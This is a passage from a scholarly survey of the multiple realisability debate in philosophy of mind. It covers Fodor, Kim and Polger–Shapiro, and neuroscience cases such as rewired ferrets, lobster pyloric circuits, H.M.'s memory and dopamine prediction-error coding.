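Separate physical laws then connect the items, P1 → Q1 for quarters, P2 → Q2 for beads, and so on. Fodor accepted that such lists must exist if every exchange of money is a physical event. He denied that the statements containing them are laws, and his argument comes to this:

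1. Some properties in the laws of the special sciences have physically different realisers.
2. To reduce such a law, one needs bridge laws that connect each of its properties to a physical kind, meaning a property that itself occurs in physical laws.
3. A list of very different physical properties, joined by "or", is not a physical kind.
4. Therefore nobody can reduce these laws to physics.

Fodor supported step 3 in two ways. A bridge law would have to cover every system of money that could exist, as well as those that have existed. Someone who lived to the end of time could list every physical form that money had ever taken, but the items would have nothing physical in common, so the list would not help them work out what else could have served as money.

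Fodor also argued that joining two laws with "or" does not make a third law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. It follows that wherever there is either sunlight on green plants or friction, there will be either carbohydrates or heat, but hardly anyone would call this another law of nature. He admitted that this argument was not a proof, because he defined kinds as the properties that occur in laws and had no independent account of what a law is.

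He thought that psychology was probably in the same position as economics. Brains might achieve the same psychological result in many different neurological ways, and a computer might achieve it without nerve cells. In that case we would need psychology even if we could watch our brains work, because neurology would not contain the concepts that psychological laws use.

### Kim's argument from jade

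Kim (1992) argued in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* that if Fodor is right about such lists, psychology has no general laws. His example is jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose we examine a million pieces of jade, find that they are all green, and conclude that all jade is green. If we then discover that every piece was jadeite, we have no evidence about the colour of nephrite. "All jade is green" combines a generalisation about jadeite with one about nephrite, and we have tested only the first.

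A property is projectible if what we observe in some of its instances gives us reason to expect the same in the next. Kim argues that jade is not projectible because its two forms are too different. In a medical example from Block, records show that 50,000 people with arthritis all improved on ibuprofen. Each of them also counts as having either arthritis or lupus. If the records therefore supported the claim that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, they would support the claim that it helps people with lupus, although they contain no information about lupus.

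Kim applied this to pain. Suppose psychologists establish that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. This happens because of how human brains are wired, so the result gives us no reason to expect the same reaction in Martians whose brains work quite differently.

A defender of general psychological laws then faces a dilemma, and Block observes that the reductionist wins either way. By natural law, a creature is in pain exactly when it has one of the realisers on the list, so either pain and the list are both kinds or neither is. If both are, the bridge law connects one kind to another and the reduction can go ahead. If neither is, there are no general laws about pain, only laws about human pain, reptile pain and so on, and researchers may be able to reduce each of those separately.

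Fodor replied to Kim in 1997, in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years*, that pain need not resemble jade. Being jade is just being jadeite or nephrite, but according to functionalists, being in pain is being in a state with a certain role, and a creature could be in such a state by some means nobody has yet thought of. Whether some laws hold for all such creatures is an empirical question, and Kim cannot answer it just by pointing out that they differ physically.

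Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, reports another of Fodor's arguments. Suppose that several physically different states all lead to anxiety. We could conclude only that each of these states leads to anxiety, or we could conclude that each is a case of pain and that pain leads to anxiety. The second claim is stronger because it also covers other realisers of pain. Fodor thought that, other things being equal, we should accept the strongest claim that fits the evidence. Sober objected that the two claims are not rivals, since both can be true. He added that strength alone is a poor guide, because anyone can strengthen a hypothesis by attaching an irrelevant one to it.

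This still leaves Kim's question of why such different realisers should obey the same law. Fodor conceded that he did not know. The title of Loewer (2009), *Why is there anything except physics?*, comes from the question Fodor ended up asking. Loewer found that Fodor wavered between two kinds of independence for the special sciences, one about what we can know and the other about the world itself.

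Natural selection could plausibly explain why some laws about pain hold across different physical mechanisms. Animals that went back to whatever had burned them would have left fewer descendants, so selection would have favoured any mechanism that made them stay away. We could then expect a newly discovered animal that feels pain to learn to avoid the causes of its pain, but not to respond to human painkillers, because responding to those drugs would have made no difference to its ancestors' survival. Pain could thus be projectible for some purposes and not for others. This would give Fodor a few general psychological laws, but far fewer than there are laws about human pain.

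Kim also argued that sciences classify things by their causal powers, and that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of its realiser. Denying the second claim would reopen the problem of how a mental property could have causal powers beyond those of its physical basis. If the realisers have different powers, pains with different realisers belong to different scientific kinds. But two things can differ in many of their powers and share the ones a science uses to classify them. A brass key and a steel key react differently to a magnet, but a locksmith may classify them together because they open the same doors.

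### Reduction one species at a time

An identity theorist can also accept that realisers vary and make the identity claim more specific. David Lewis suggested this in a 1969 review of the book that contained Putnam's paper. The winning lottery number may be 61 one week and 03 the next. In the same way, pain may be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs.

Physicists accept that temperature has different physical bases in different systems. Nagel's link between temperature and kinetic energy applied to gases. The account is different for a solid, whose molecules can only vibrate about fixed positions, and a vacuum can have a temperature because it contains radiation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several reductionists have used this example, since few people conclude from it that physics cannot explain temperature.

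Kim called this strategy local reduction. Its bridge laws have the form "if x is human, then x is in pain if and only if x is in neural state N". With enough of these laws, one could derive the laws of human psychology from human neurophysiology, and do the same separately for reptiles.

The obvious difficulty is that brains also vary within a species. If people's brains differ enough, each person will need separate bridge laws, and if Anna's brain changes enough, she will need different ones in different years. Kim answered that neuroscientists look for mechanisms common to all normal members of a species, and probably have good reason to expect to find them. Even if they failed, he added, each person's psychology would still depend on and be reducible to that person's own neurobiology. This preserves his claim that psychology depends on neurobiology, but it gives up most of what made reduction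 attractive, because a separate theory of Anna in 2026 would not explain why she and her mother both remember a number longer after repeating it to themselves.

Block raised a different objection, asking what human pain and canine pain have in common that makes both of them pain if they are different physical states. Kim replied that they share the same pattern of causes and effects, and that a functionalist can say no more than this. He offered two ways of fitting this into his own view. One is to identify pain with the whole list of its realisers. The other, which he called more radical, is to say that we have a general concept of pain but that no single property corresponds to it.

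The first way mistakenly treats a role as a list of the things that fill it. Suppose a chess club had three treasurers, Alice, Bob and Carla, and closed before appointing a fourth. Being the treasurer still meant keeping the club's accounts, and Alice could have existed without ever doing that. The second way avoids this mistake, but it implies that someone who says both dogs and people feel pain is not attributing the same property to both. That is a serious drawback unless there turn out to be no general laws about pain.

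### Whether a list can explain

Sober challenged Fodor's argument at another step. Suppose someone validly derives the higher-level law S1 → S2 from true premises: the long list of physical laws, P1 → Q1, P2 → Q2 and so on, and the bridge principles that contain "or". Fodor would say that this is no reduction, because the bridge principles are not laws. Sober replied that the derivation makes the higher-level law less mysterious to him, and that he does not see how the word "or" could change this.

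Sober also doubted that laws never contain lists. At a given pressure, water boils whenever the temperature around it is above 100°C, so it boils at 101°C, 102°C and so on. One can object that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, whereas the realisers in Fodor's cases produce their effects in different ways. Sober granted the difference but said nobody had shown why it should stop a list from appearing in a law.

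A stronger objection is that we could not draw up the list using physics alone. Physics gives us no reason to group quarters with shell beads, so we would have to do economics first to know which physical events belong on the list. Block makes the related point that if researchers have to do psychology to discover the physical premises, deriving psychological laws from those premises explains less than they might have hoped. Sober is right that the derivation explains how each case works, but it doesn't explain why the cases were worth grouping.

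Putnam had gone further than Fodor and argued that the lower-level explanation may be a terrible one even for a single event. In Putnam's example, a cubical peg 15/16 of an inch wide fits through a square hole one inch wide, but not through a round hole one inch across. He said that the shapes and sizes explain this, and that a description of every particle in the wood would add only irrelevant detail. Sober replied that an explanation with more detail than we want is still an explanation.

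The physical detail can also be useful. Sober imagines that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all smokers inhale the first and have a 20% risk of lung cancer, while the other half inhale the second and have a 10% risk. The law about smoking in general gives a risk of 15%, which is wrong for every smoker once we know which carcinogen each inhales. That figure would also change if manufacturers switched ingredients. A psychological law that averages over different neural mechanisms could be unreliable in the same way.

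The choice between a more general explanation and a more detailed one seems to depend more on what we want to know, though Sober thought it was a matter of taste. The geometry is enough to tell us whether a glass peg of the same size would fit, but we need to know about wood to tell whether the wooden one will splinter when we hit it with a hammer.

### Why psychologists still need the brain

If the argument from multiple realisability is sound, pain is not identical to any one type of brain state, and nobody can reduce the general laws of psychology by finding one neural condition for each psychological property. Token physicalism could still be true, because each individual pain may be a physical event. Local reduction also remains possible, at least where the members of a species are sufficiently alike.

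The argument does not show that neuroscience can contribute little to psychology, though people have sometimes drawn that further conclusion. If octopuses store memories differently from humans, that is no reason for someone who studies human memory to ignore the human brain. Variation between people would be more of a problem, but it would also give psychologists good reason to find out how many mechanisms there are and who has which.

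Fodor himself expected psychological laws to have exceptions that only a lower-level science could explain. Pendulum clocks and quartz clocks both keep time, so we can predict that either will still be roughly right tomorrow. But to explain why a pendulum clock starts losing time in hot weather, we need to know that its rod has expanded. Fodor thought the main purpose of reduction was to explain how physical mechanisms produce behaviour that fits the higher-level laws, and sometimes behaviour that does not.

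Multiple realisation may even make neural evidence more valuable, because we can then infer less about the cause of a behaviour from the behaviour alone. In 1987, Bandura and his colleagues found that opioids produce only part of the benefit of pain-control training, which they could not have learned by measuring only confidence and endurance. This matters to a psychologist who teaches the same methods to a patient on naltrexone, an opioid blocker prescribed for alcohol dependence, because the training may work less well.

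## Whether nervous systems really perform one function in different ways

Putnam's claim about hunger in mammals and octopuses was a conjecture about physiology, but he offered no physiological evidence of it in either animal. For about thirty years most philosophers assumed he was right. Since the late 1990s a number of them have checked his claim against the neuroscience, and many now doubt it. They disagree partly about what nerve cells do, but mostly about what should count as doing the same thing in a different way.

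### Grain, corkscrews and four criteria

Bechtel and Mundale argued in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997), and again in a longer article with the same title (1999), that the claim looks true only because people describe minds in less detail than brains. Saying that a hungry octopus and a hungry person are in the same state ignores what they eat, how they look for it and when they stop. If we ignored as much detail about their brains, their brains might count as being in the same state too. If we described their psychology and their brains in detail, we would find differences in both.

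Bechtel and Mundale also pointed to how neuroscientists work. Korbinian Brodmann, who divided the human cortex into 47 areas in the early twentieth century, compared 55 species and gave matching areas the same numbers. Researchers still use macaques to study human vision. They also average brain scans over many people and get clear results, which they could hardly do if every brain worked differently.

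The evidence that different brains perform a function in the same way is weaker than it looks. If 15 people in a study use one region for a task and five use another, the average may show only the first region. Humans and macaques inherited much of their visual system from a common ancestor, so we should expect similarities. Sungsu Kim (2002), in *Testing Multiple Realizability*, objected that such inherited traits are the wrong evidence and that the test has to use traits that evolved separately. Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, added that researchers identify many brain areas partly by their function. If they use function to match areas across two brains, it is not surprising that the matched areas have the same function.

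The advice to match the grain is also hard to follow. The Brains Blog's *What is "the grain problem"?* observes that we can list psychological abilities from coarse to fine, such as vision, colour vision and normal three-colour vision, but that the matching list for the brain is unclear. Nobody has said whether colour vision is as coarse as a region of cortex, a type of cell or a protein.

In 2000, Lawrence Shapiro proposed a test that does not need a common scale. Two realisers count as different only if they differ in the properties that enable them to do the job. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design remove corks in the same way, because both metals are rigid enough. A waiter's corkscrew, with one lever that rests on the rim of the bottle, and a winged one, with two arms that turn toothed wheels, do it in different ways. Shapiro thought this created a dilemma. If the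 realisers have no such differences, there is only one way to do the job. If they do, there may be hardly any laws that cover them all, apart from trivial ones such as that corkscrews remove corks. Rosenberg (2001) replied that whatever produces multiple realisation in nature, such as natural selection, also produces the kind of differences Shapiro asked for.

Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), turned the idea into four criteria. Things of type A and things of type B are multiple realisers of some kind if:

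1. One scientific model or classification, S1, counts As and Bs as the same kind.
2. Another, S2, counts them as different kinds.
3. The factors that lead S2 to separate As from Bs are among those that lead S1 to group them together.
4. The relevant variation between As and Bs in S2 is distinct from the variation between them that S1 treats as variation within a kind.

Suppose S1 sorts kitchen tools by their use and S2 sorts them by how one would repair them. The waiter's corkscrew and the winged one meet all four criteria. Each is a corkscrew because of the mechanism that pulls the cork, and a repairer would tell them apart by that same mechanism. Two corkscrews with handles of different colours fail the third criterion, because colour has nothing to do with removing corks. A slight difference in handle length does affect the pull, but it is ordinary variation among corkscrews of one type,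 so two corkscrews that differ only in this way fail the fourth criterion.

Polger and Shapiro chose these criteria so that any case that met them would count, at least at first sight, against identifying a mental kind with a kind of brain process. Other philosophers set weaker criteria. Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett, who defend multiple realisation, think it occurs whenever different sets of lower-level properties produce the same higher-level one. One of their examples is the opsins, light-sensitive proteins in the eye that vary slightly among people with normal colour vision. Polger and Shapiro answer that this is only individual variation, like differences in the length of a handle. The variation slightly affects which mixtures of light a person accepts as a match, so people with different opsins do not have exactly the same colour vision. By Aizawa and Gillett's standard, multiple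 realisation is probably everywhere, but many of the cases would not count against identifying mental kinds with kinds of brain process.

### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

Surgeons can make one part of a ferret's brain take over work that another part normally does. If they cut off the usual input to a newborn ferret's auditory thalamus, which relays signals from the ears to the cortex, fibres from the eyes grow into it instead. The auditory cortex then receives signals from the eyes.

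Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested whether such animals see with this cortex or hear light as sound. They rewired only one hemisphere. According to Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), they trained the ferrets to go left when the normal hemisphere received a light and right when they heard a sound. Then they presented a light that only the rewired pathway could detect. A ferret that perceived it as a sound should have gone right, but the animals went left. They could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones through the rewired pathway, although it could not resolve stripes as fine as the normal pathway can.

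The auditory cortex had meanwhile changed a great deal. In *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found that it contained a map of the retina instead of a normal ferret's map of sound frequencies. In normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to edges at a particular angle. Cells that prefer the same angle lie together, and these groups meet at points called pinwheels, around which the preferred angle changes step by step. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) found the same kind of arrangement in the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets. The cells were as selective for angle as those in normal visual cortex. But there were only 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in the visual cortex of three normal animals, and the groups were larger and less regular.

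The wiring within the cortex had changed too. When Sharma and his colleagues injected a tracer at one point, they found about 12 separate patches of connected cells in both normal visual cortex and rewired auditory cortex, but only four in normal auditory cortex. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, found that rewiring altered the links between the two hemispheres but not those from the thalamus to the cortex.

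The rewired ferrets are a poor example of one function with two mechanisms. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sceptics object that these animals saw much less well than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had taken on some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. So the rewired and normal animals only partly share a function and only partly differ in mechanism, and we cannot tell whether normal sight would be possible with the remaining differences in mechanism. The cortex may not be the cause of the poor acuity, since there is evidence that the rerouted fibres come from a class of retinal cells that carry little fine detail.

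The experiment does rule out the simpler theory that vision is activity in a particular place, because a ferret can see with tissue that would normally have served hearing. But if that tissue works in roughly the way visual cortex does, the experiment is little evidence against the theory that vision is a type of process, wherever it happens.

### Twenty million lobster circuits

Biologists use "degeneracy" for cases in which structurally different elements perform the same function. Figdor argues that this is the right notion of multiple realisation for living animals, and that neuroscientists already use it. A person's two kidneys are an example of redundancy rather than degeneracy, because they do the same work in the same way.

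The best-quantified example comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells that controls the movements of a lobster's stomach. Three groups of its cells fire in a fixed order, about once every second and a half, in a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely tuned the properties of the cells and synapses must be to produce it.

They built a simplified circuit on a computer, with one model cell for each group and seven synapses between them. Two of the cells had five versions each and the third had six, which gives 150 combinations of cells. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from absent to strong enough to dictate the voltage of the receiving cell, which gives 135,000 combinations of strengths. They ran all 20,250,000 possible circuits.

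In 4,047,375 of these, or 20%, the cells fired in the right order. Prinz and her colleagues then measured 15 features, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, in recordings from 99 lobsters. They accepted a circuit only if its value for every feature lay within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, about 2.2% of the total.

The successful circuits had surprisingly little in common. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every value tested, including zero. The seventh, between the two cells that follow the pacemaker, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, although the values tested went up to 100. It is also weak in real animals. Even among 633 circuits that matched one another to within 10% on all 15 features, most synapses varied over the whole range of strengths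 that affects the cells.

These circuits come closer to meeting Polger and Shapiro's criteria than the ferrets do, because they produce the same rhythm but differ in the properties that produce it. Many pairs do seem open to the objection that they have the same three types of cell and differ only in degree, like corkscrews with longer and shorter handles. But a synapse with a strength of zero is a missing connection, so some circuits may rely on a connection that others lack, which looks more like the difference between a corkscrew with one lever and a corkscrew with two.

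However, the circuits were only simulations, and real lobsters may use only a small part of the range. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues drew on their own recordings and models to question whether animals build circuits from such different components. Some evidence suggests that they do. Physiologists who measured the electrical currents in the same identifiable cell in different animals found that they differed several-fold. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) connected living stomatogastric cells to a simulated partner. The cells differed in how easily they fired, but the experimenters could get similar rhythms by adjusting the connection and adding an artificial current. The experiment shows that one difference can compensate for another in living cells, but not how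 often this happens in the animal.

Circuits that behave alike in one set of conditions may behave differently in another. A lobster's nervous system releases many substances that alter the rhythm, and Prinz and her colleagues acknowledged that requiring a circuit to cope with them might rule out many of the solutions they had found. More recently, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested how 100 model circuits with different settings but similar output responded to disturbances. The rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells themselves. If a circuit's function is to keep the rhythm going through such disturbances, and not just to produce it once, fewer circuits perform it.

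Even if lobsters vary as much as the simulations, that variation would be only indirect evidence that psychological functions have several mechanisms, because a stomach rhythm is not a mental state. It would still make the claim more plausible, since it would be odd if larger circuits with many more adjustable parts had fewer ways of producing the same output.

### Recovery after brain damage

People who regain an ability after brain damage may have acquired a new realiser for it. In *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, Maimon and Hemmo (2022) examined several kinds of neural reorganisation and concluded that none supports multiple realisation.

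They discuss left-hemisphere strokes that cause aphasia, the loss of the ability to produce or understand language. Soon after the stroke, language tasks produce almost no activity in either hemisphere. Over the next few months, areas on the right that mirror the damaged ones become active. Later, if the person recovers well, activity returns to the left, in areas that the stroke spared or only temporarily disabled.

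Maimon and Hemmo point out that the right hemisphere restores language only to a limited extent, so the person does not have the same ability as before. People who recover well tend to regain their original mechanism. This is a good reply to the claim that recovery from aphasia obviously proves multiple realisation. Children might be a harder case for Maimon and Hemmo because they often recover much better than adults, but one would still have to show that a child's right hemisphere handles language by a different mechanism, rather than by the same mechanism in a different place.

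They also argue, less convincingly, that no different kind of mechanism is involved, since the connections in the right hemisphere already existed before the stroke, when the left hemisphere suppressed them. A hospital's emergency generator also exists before a power cut, but it is still a different way of supplying electricity. Whether the mechanism is different depends on how the right hemisphere processes language once it becomes active.

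Their definition also sets a very high standard, since it requires multiple realisers to share no relevant physical property. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one would not count as multiple realisers, because each has a metal spiral that grips the cork. The standard has a precedent in Fodor, whose examples were of realisers with nothing physical in common. But two mechanisms can share a part and still work differently.

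The same article discusses blind Braille readers, whose visual cortex becomes active when they read but not when they merely sweep a finger over the dots. Sighted volunteers who wore a blindfold for several days showed similar activity while reading by touch, and it stopped almost as soon as they took the blindfold off. New connections could not have formed and disappeared that quickly, so the links between touch and the visual cortex must have been there already.

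Maimon and Hemmo draw a dilemma from this. If the blind reader has the same kind of visual experience as a sighted one, then the same experience goes with the same brain activity, as identity theorists would expect. If the experiences differ, then two different experiences go with the same brain activity, which violates supervenience. But "activity in the visual cortex" covers many different states. Different cells may fire in two people's visual cortices, and supervenience requires only some physical difference between people whose experiences differ. The dilemma reverses the mistake Bechtel and Mundale warned about, because it describes the brain more coarsely than the experience.

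Recovery therefore gives little support to either side. Patients who lose a brain area without ever losing the ability it supports might be more useful. Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued in 2002 that if either of two brain systems is enough for a task, damage to one may produce no symptoms. Doctors naturally study patients who can no longer do something, so they may miss the cases that would show two mechanisms for one function.

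### Bees, people and electric fish

The mushroom bodies that bees use for memory are plainly different from the human hippocampus, but it is difficult to show that the two do the same thing. After surgeons removed much of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he could still learn new skills, such as tracing a shape that he saw only in a mirror. The best-known work on the mushroom bodies concerns how insects learn that a smell means food, and people with damage like Molaison's can often still learn simple associations of that sort. The mushroom bodies and the hippocampus may therefore support different kinds of memory.

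One could compare abilities that are more alike, such as finding the way back to a place, which both bees and rats can do. An identity theorist may then look for a common mechanism at a lower level. The philosopher John Bickle argued in 2003 that very different animals use the same molecules to turn short-lasting memories into long-lasting ones. This similarity is important, but it does not show that the animals remember in the same way, since two computers with identical transistors can search for a name by different methods. For now the bee is only a promising example of one function performed in a different way, because its anatomy certainly differs from the rat's but it is still doubtful whether the function is the same.

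The philosopher Brian Keeley discussed a stronger example in 2000. Some fish in South America and others in Africa surround themselves with a weak oscillating electric field, which they use to sense nearby objects. When two fish have nearly the same frequency, their fields interfere, and each fish shifts its frequency away from the other's. This ability evolved separately on the two continents. Both kinds of fish work out which way to shift by comparing the timing and strength of the signal at different points on the skin. But the South American fish compare the timing in the midbrain, while the African fish use a different circuit at an earlier stage of processing, in the hindbrain.

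This case seems to meet all four criteria. The behaviour is the same in some detail, the circuits that differ are the ones that produce it, and the difference is much larger than the variation among fish of one species. It also meets Sungsu Kim's requirement that the traits evolved separately. In Marr's terms, though, the fish differ only in their hardware, because both use much the same algorithm. And an electric reflex, like a stomach rhythm, is very different from belief or pain.

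In *Autonomy and Multiple Realization*, Richardson defends multiple realisation with real biological cases. He concludes that they give higher-level explanations some independence, without the drastic consequences that critics fear. Polger and Shapiro do not deny that some such cases exist. In the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017), they expect some psychological kinds to turn out to be identical to neural kinds and others to have several realisers. The remaining disagreement is largely about how many psychological kinds fall into each group.

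### How much belongs to the function

Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that Putnam's bet looks much worse now than it did in 1967, because a function limits what can perform it. Neuroscientists have since found that the brain's workings depend on much besides neurons firing, including chemical signals and the cells that surround and supply neurons. This makes it harder to imagine replacing a nerve cell with a chip than it would be if the cell only added up its inputs and either fired or didn't.

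Some neurons, for example, release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through the membranes of neighbouring cells, changes how they respond and widens nearby blood vessels. A chip that only sent electrical pulses would do none of this. Engineers could add a device to imitate each effect, but the more effects a substitute has to reproduce, in the right places and at the right speed, the more it will have to resemble a brain.

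Cao's argument is strongest against the idea that almost anything could have a mind if it were organised in the right way. It is less clear that the argument excludes every realiser other than a brain, because we would first have to know which of the brain's effects belong to the psychological function. Including all of them would make it true by definition that only brains could have psychological properties.

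Psychological laws offer a way to decide what belongs to a function. A substitute for Anna's memory should make the same kinds of mistake as she does and benefit as much from repetition. If the effect of nitric oxide on blood vessels makes no difference to what she remembers, how quickly she recalls it or what mistakes she makes, a psychologist has no reason to include it in the function. If it does make a difference, it is part of the function, and we would need experiments on brains to find that out.

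## How facts about the brain constrain psychological theories

Bandura's rule that psychology may not violate what the nervous system can do is of little use unless it excludes theories that people hold. In the 1980s the computer scientist Jerome Feldman argued that it excludes many of them. His main argument relied on only one fact about nerve cells, that they are slow.

### The hundred-step argument

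Feldman and Dana Ballard published the argument in 1982. A single impulse lasts about a millisecond, but a cell must also collect signals from other cells before it fires, so suppose that one step takes 5 milliseconds. People can name a picture or decide whether a sound is an English noun in about 500 milliseconds. Then

500 ms ÷ 5 ms per step = 100 steps

The brain can therefore take at most about 100 steps, one after another, to get from the picture to the name. The true number is probably lower, since seeing the picture and moving the mouth take up part of the half-second. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues pointed out in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987) that the best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks.

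Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, describe a way of adding two numbers that the limit excludes. It takes 1 from the second number and adds 1 to the first until the second reaches zero. Adding a million and a million this way takes a million rounds, or about 83 minutes at 5 milliseconds each, and most people give the answer in under a second. The school method has only seven columns to add, so it falls well within the limit. Timing people would also provide evidence against the counting method, because they take only a little longer to add larger numbers, whereas the method would take twice as long if the second number were twice as large. But we can infer that a quick answer took few steps only because we know how slow nerve cells are. A computer chip could finish all million rounds in a fraction of a second.

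The limit applies only to steps that happen one after another. Comparing a face with ten thousand remembered faces one at a time would take 50 seconds. If the brain made all the comparisons at once and then ran a knockout tournament between the results, finding the best match would take 14 rounds, or about 70 milliseconds. So we may well compare each face we see with every face we remember, as long as we do it in parallel.

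Parallel processing needs many cells, however, and Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, combined the limit on time with a limit on the number of cells. About a million fibres leave each eye. A brain with a separate cell to check for a line between every two points would need between half a trillion and a trillion cells, far more than the hundred billion or so he estimated the human brain has. Checking the lines one by one would be too slow. He also estimated that a cell firing 100 times a second can send another cell only about five bits, enough to pick out one letter of the alphabet. A theory in which one cell passes the whole structure of a sentence to another must therefore be wrong.

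Feldman went too far in concluding that the hundred-step rule eliminates "any conventional computer model" of the mind. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn were defending the view that people think by applying rules to sentence-like symbols. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they replied that the argument excludes only the absurd idea that brains run programs the way electronic computers do. They added that neural firing might not be the process that matters. A course page from the University of Hong Kong makes two related objections. What counts as one step depends on how complex the steps are, since pressing "print" is one action for the user and thousands for the computer. A program that works on symbols can also carry out many operations at once.

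Chater and Oaksford answered that even a limit ten or a hundred times higher would still be severe. The counting method would still fail at 10,000 steps. Programs that work on symbols typically needed millions of steps, so their defenders had to produce one that kept within the limit, not just say that one might exist. This seems right, but it counts only against particular versions of the theory of symbols, not against the general theory. The limit also matters much less for slow thinking, since someone who considers a chess move for a minute has time for 12,000 steps.

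### Henry Molaison and the kinds of memory

The hundred-step argument rules out theories but does not suggest new ones. The surgery on Henry Molaison, known as H.M. until his death in 2008, did more to change what psychologists believed. William Scoville operated to relieve Molaison's epilepsy, and the psychologist Brenda Milner then studied what Molaison could and could not remember.

Molaison could repeat a short list of digits about as well as other people. He once kept the number 584 in mind for a quarter of an hour by constantly working out schemes for remembering it. About a minute after he stopped, he had forgotten both the number and being asked to remember it. Yet when Milner had him trace a star while looking in a mirror, his errors fell over three days, although he did not remember having done it before. Holding information briefly, learning a skill and remembering events therefore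 seemed to be separate abilities.

Psychologists had some evidence for these divisions without looking at the brain. In 1890 William James distinguished between what is still in mind and what we have to bring back. When people hear a list of words and recall it at once, they do best on the first few and the last few. Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz found in 1966 that 30 seconds of counting before recall removed the advantage of the last words but not that of the first, as one would expect if the last words were in a temporary store. But Arthur Melton had argued from other evidence in 1963 that forgetting over seconds and over days follows the same laws, so there was no need for two systems. When Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin proposed their influential theory of separate stores in 1968, they counted Milner's patients among their best evidence.

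The separation between skills and memories of events was harder to see in healthy people, because they normally acquire both together. A child who learns to ride a bicycle also remembers falling off it. In 1911 the psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient with amnesia who would not shake his hand after he had pricked her with a hidden pin, though she could not say why. Edward Tolman suggested in 1949 that there are several kinds of learning. Molaison's tracing was much clearer evidence of the separation, and it started decades of research on what people with amnesia can still learn.

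In 1996 Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire tested amnesic patients and patients with Parkinson's disease on a task in which people learn to forecast the weather from patterns on cards. The amnesic patients learned to do it about as well as healthy people but remembered little about the session. The Parkinson's patients remembered the session well but failed to learn the forecasting. These results answer the kind of objection that tracing a star may just be easier to learn than a list of events, so that a single damaged system could still manage it. A difference in difficulty would not make the two groups fail on opposite tasks.

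All these results are measurements of behaviour, so if Scoville had removed a different part of the brain with the same consequences, Milner could have drawn the same conclusion about memory. The operation produced a combination of abilities that psychologists could hardly have found in a healthy person. The conclusion about memory is safer than the one about anatomy, because later scans and a post-mortem study of Molaison's brain showed that some of his hippocampus had survived and that the damage extended to the surrounding cortex.

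### Dopamine and prediction errors

Dopamine is a chemical that some nerve cells release to influence others. Recordings from the cells that release it are probably the best-known case of neuroscientists finding something that a psychological theory had already described.

The theory came from experiments on animal learning. If food always follows a light, a rat learns to expect food when it sees the light. If the experimenter then adds a sound to the light and food still follows, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Leon Kamin described this effect, known as blocking, in the late 1960s. It suggests that animals learn when a reward differs from what they expected, not merely when two things occur together. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation in 1972. Baron (2018), in *Forms of explanation and why they may matter*, lists their theory among the psychological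 principles that stand without reduction to biology. In the early 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the idea from whole trials to successive moments within a trial.

In Sutton and Barto's version, the learner has at each moment t an estimate V̂(t) of the total reward still to come. The prediction error is

δ(t) = r(t) + γV̂(t+1) − V̂(t)

where r(t) is the reward at that moment and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The error is positive if things turn out better than the learner expected and negative if they turn out worse. After each trial, the learner raises or lowers the estimates that led to the error.

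In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared this formula with recordings from dopamine cells in monkeys. Suppose that a drop of juice is worth 1 and, for simplicity, that γ is 1.

- Before the monkey has learned anything, it gets juice without warning. Both estimates are 0, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the cell fires a burst just after the juice.
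- After several days of training, a light reliably comes before the juice. The monkey cannot tell when the light will appear, so the estimate jumps from 0 to 1 when it does, and the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The cell now fires at the light and does not respond to the juice.
- The light appears but the monkey makes a mistake and gets no juice. At the moment when the juice should have come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the cell fires less than its normal background rate.

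In the last result, the cell's firing drops more than a second after the light, at a moment when nothing happens, so some internal process must be tracking when the juice is due. The recordings also count against the older idea that dopamine simply signals pleasure, since the monkey presumably still enjoys juice that it expects.

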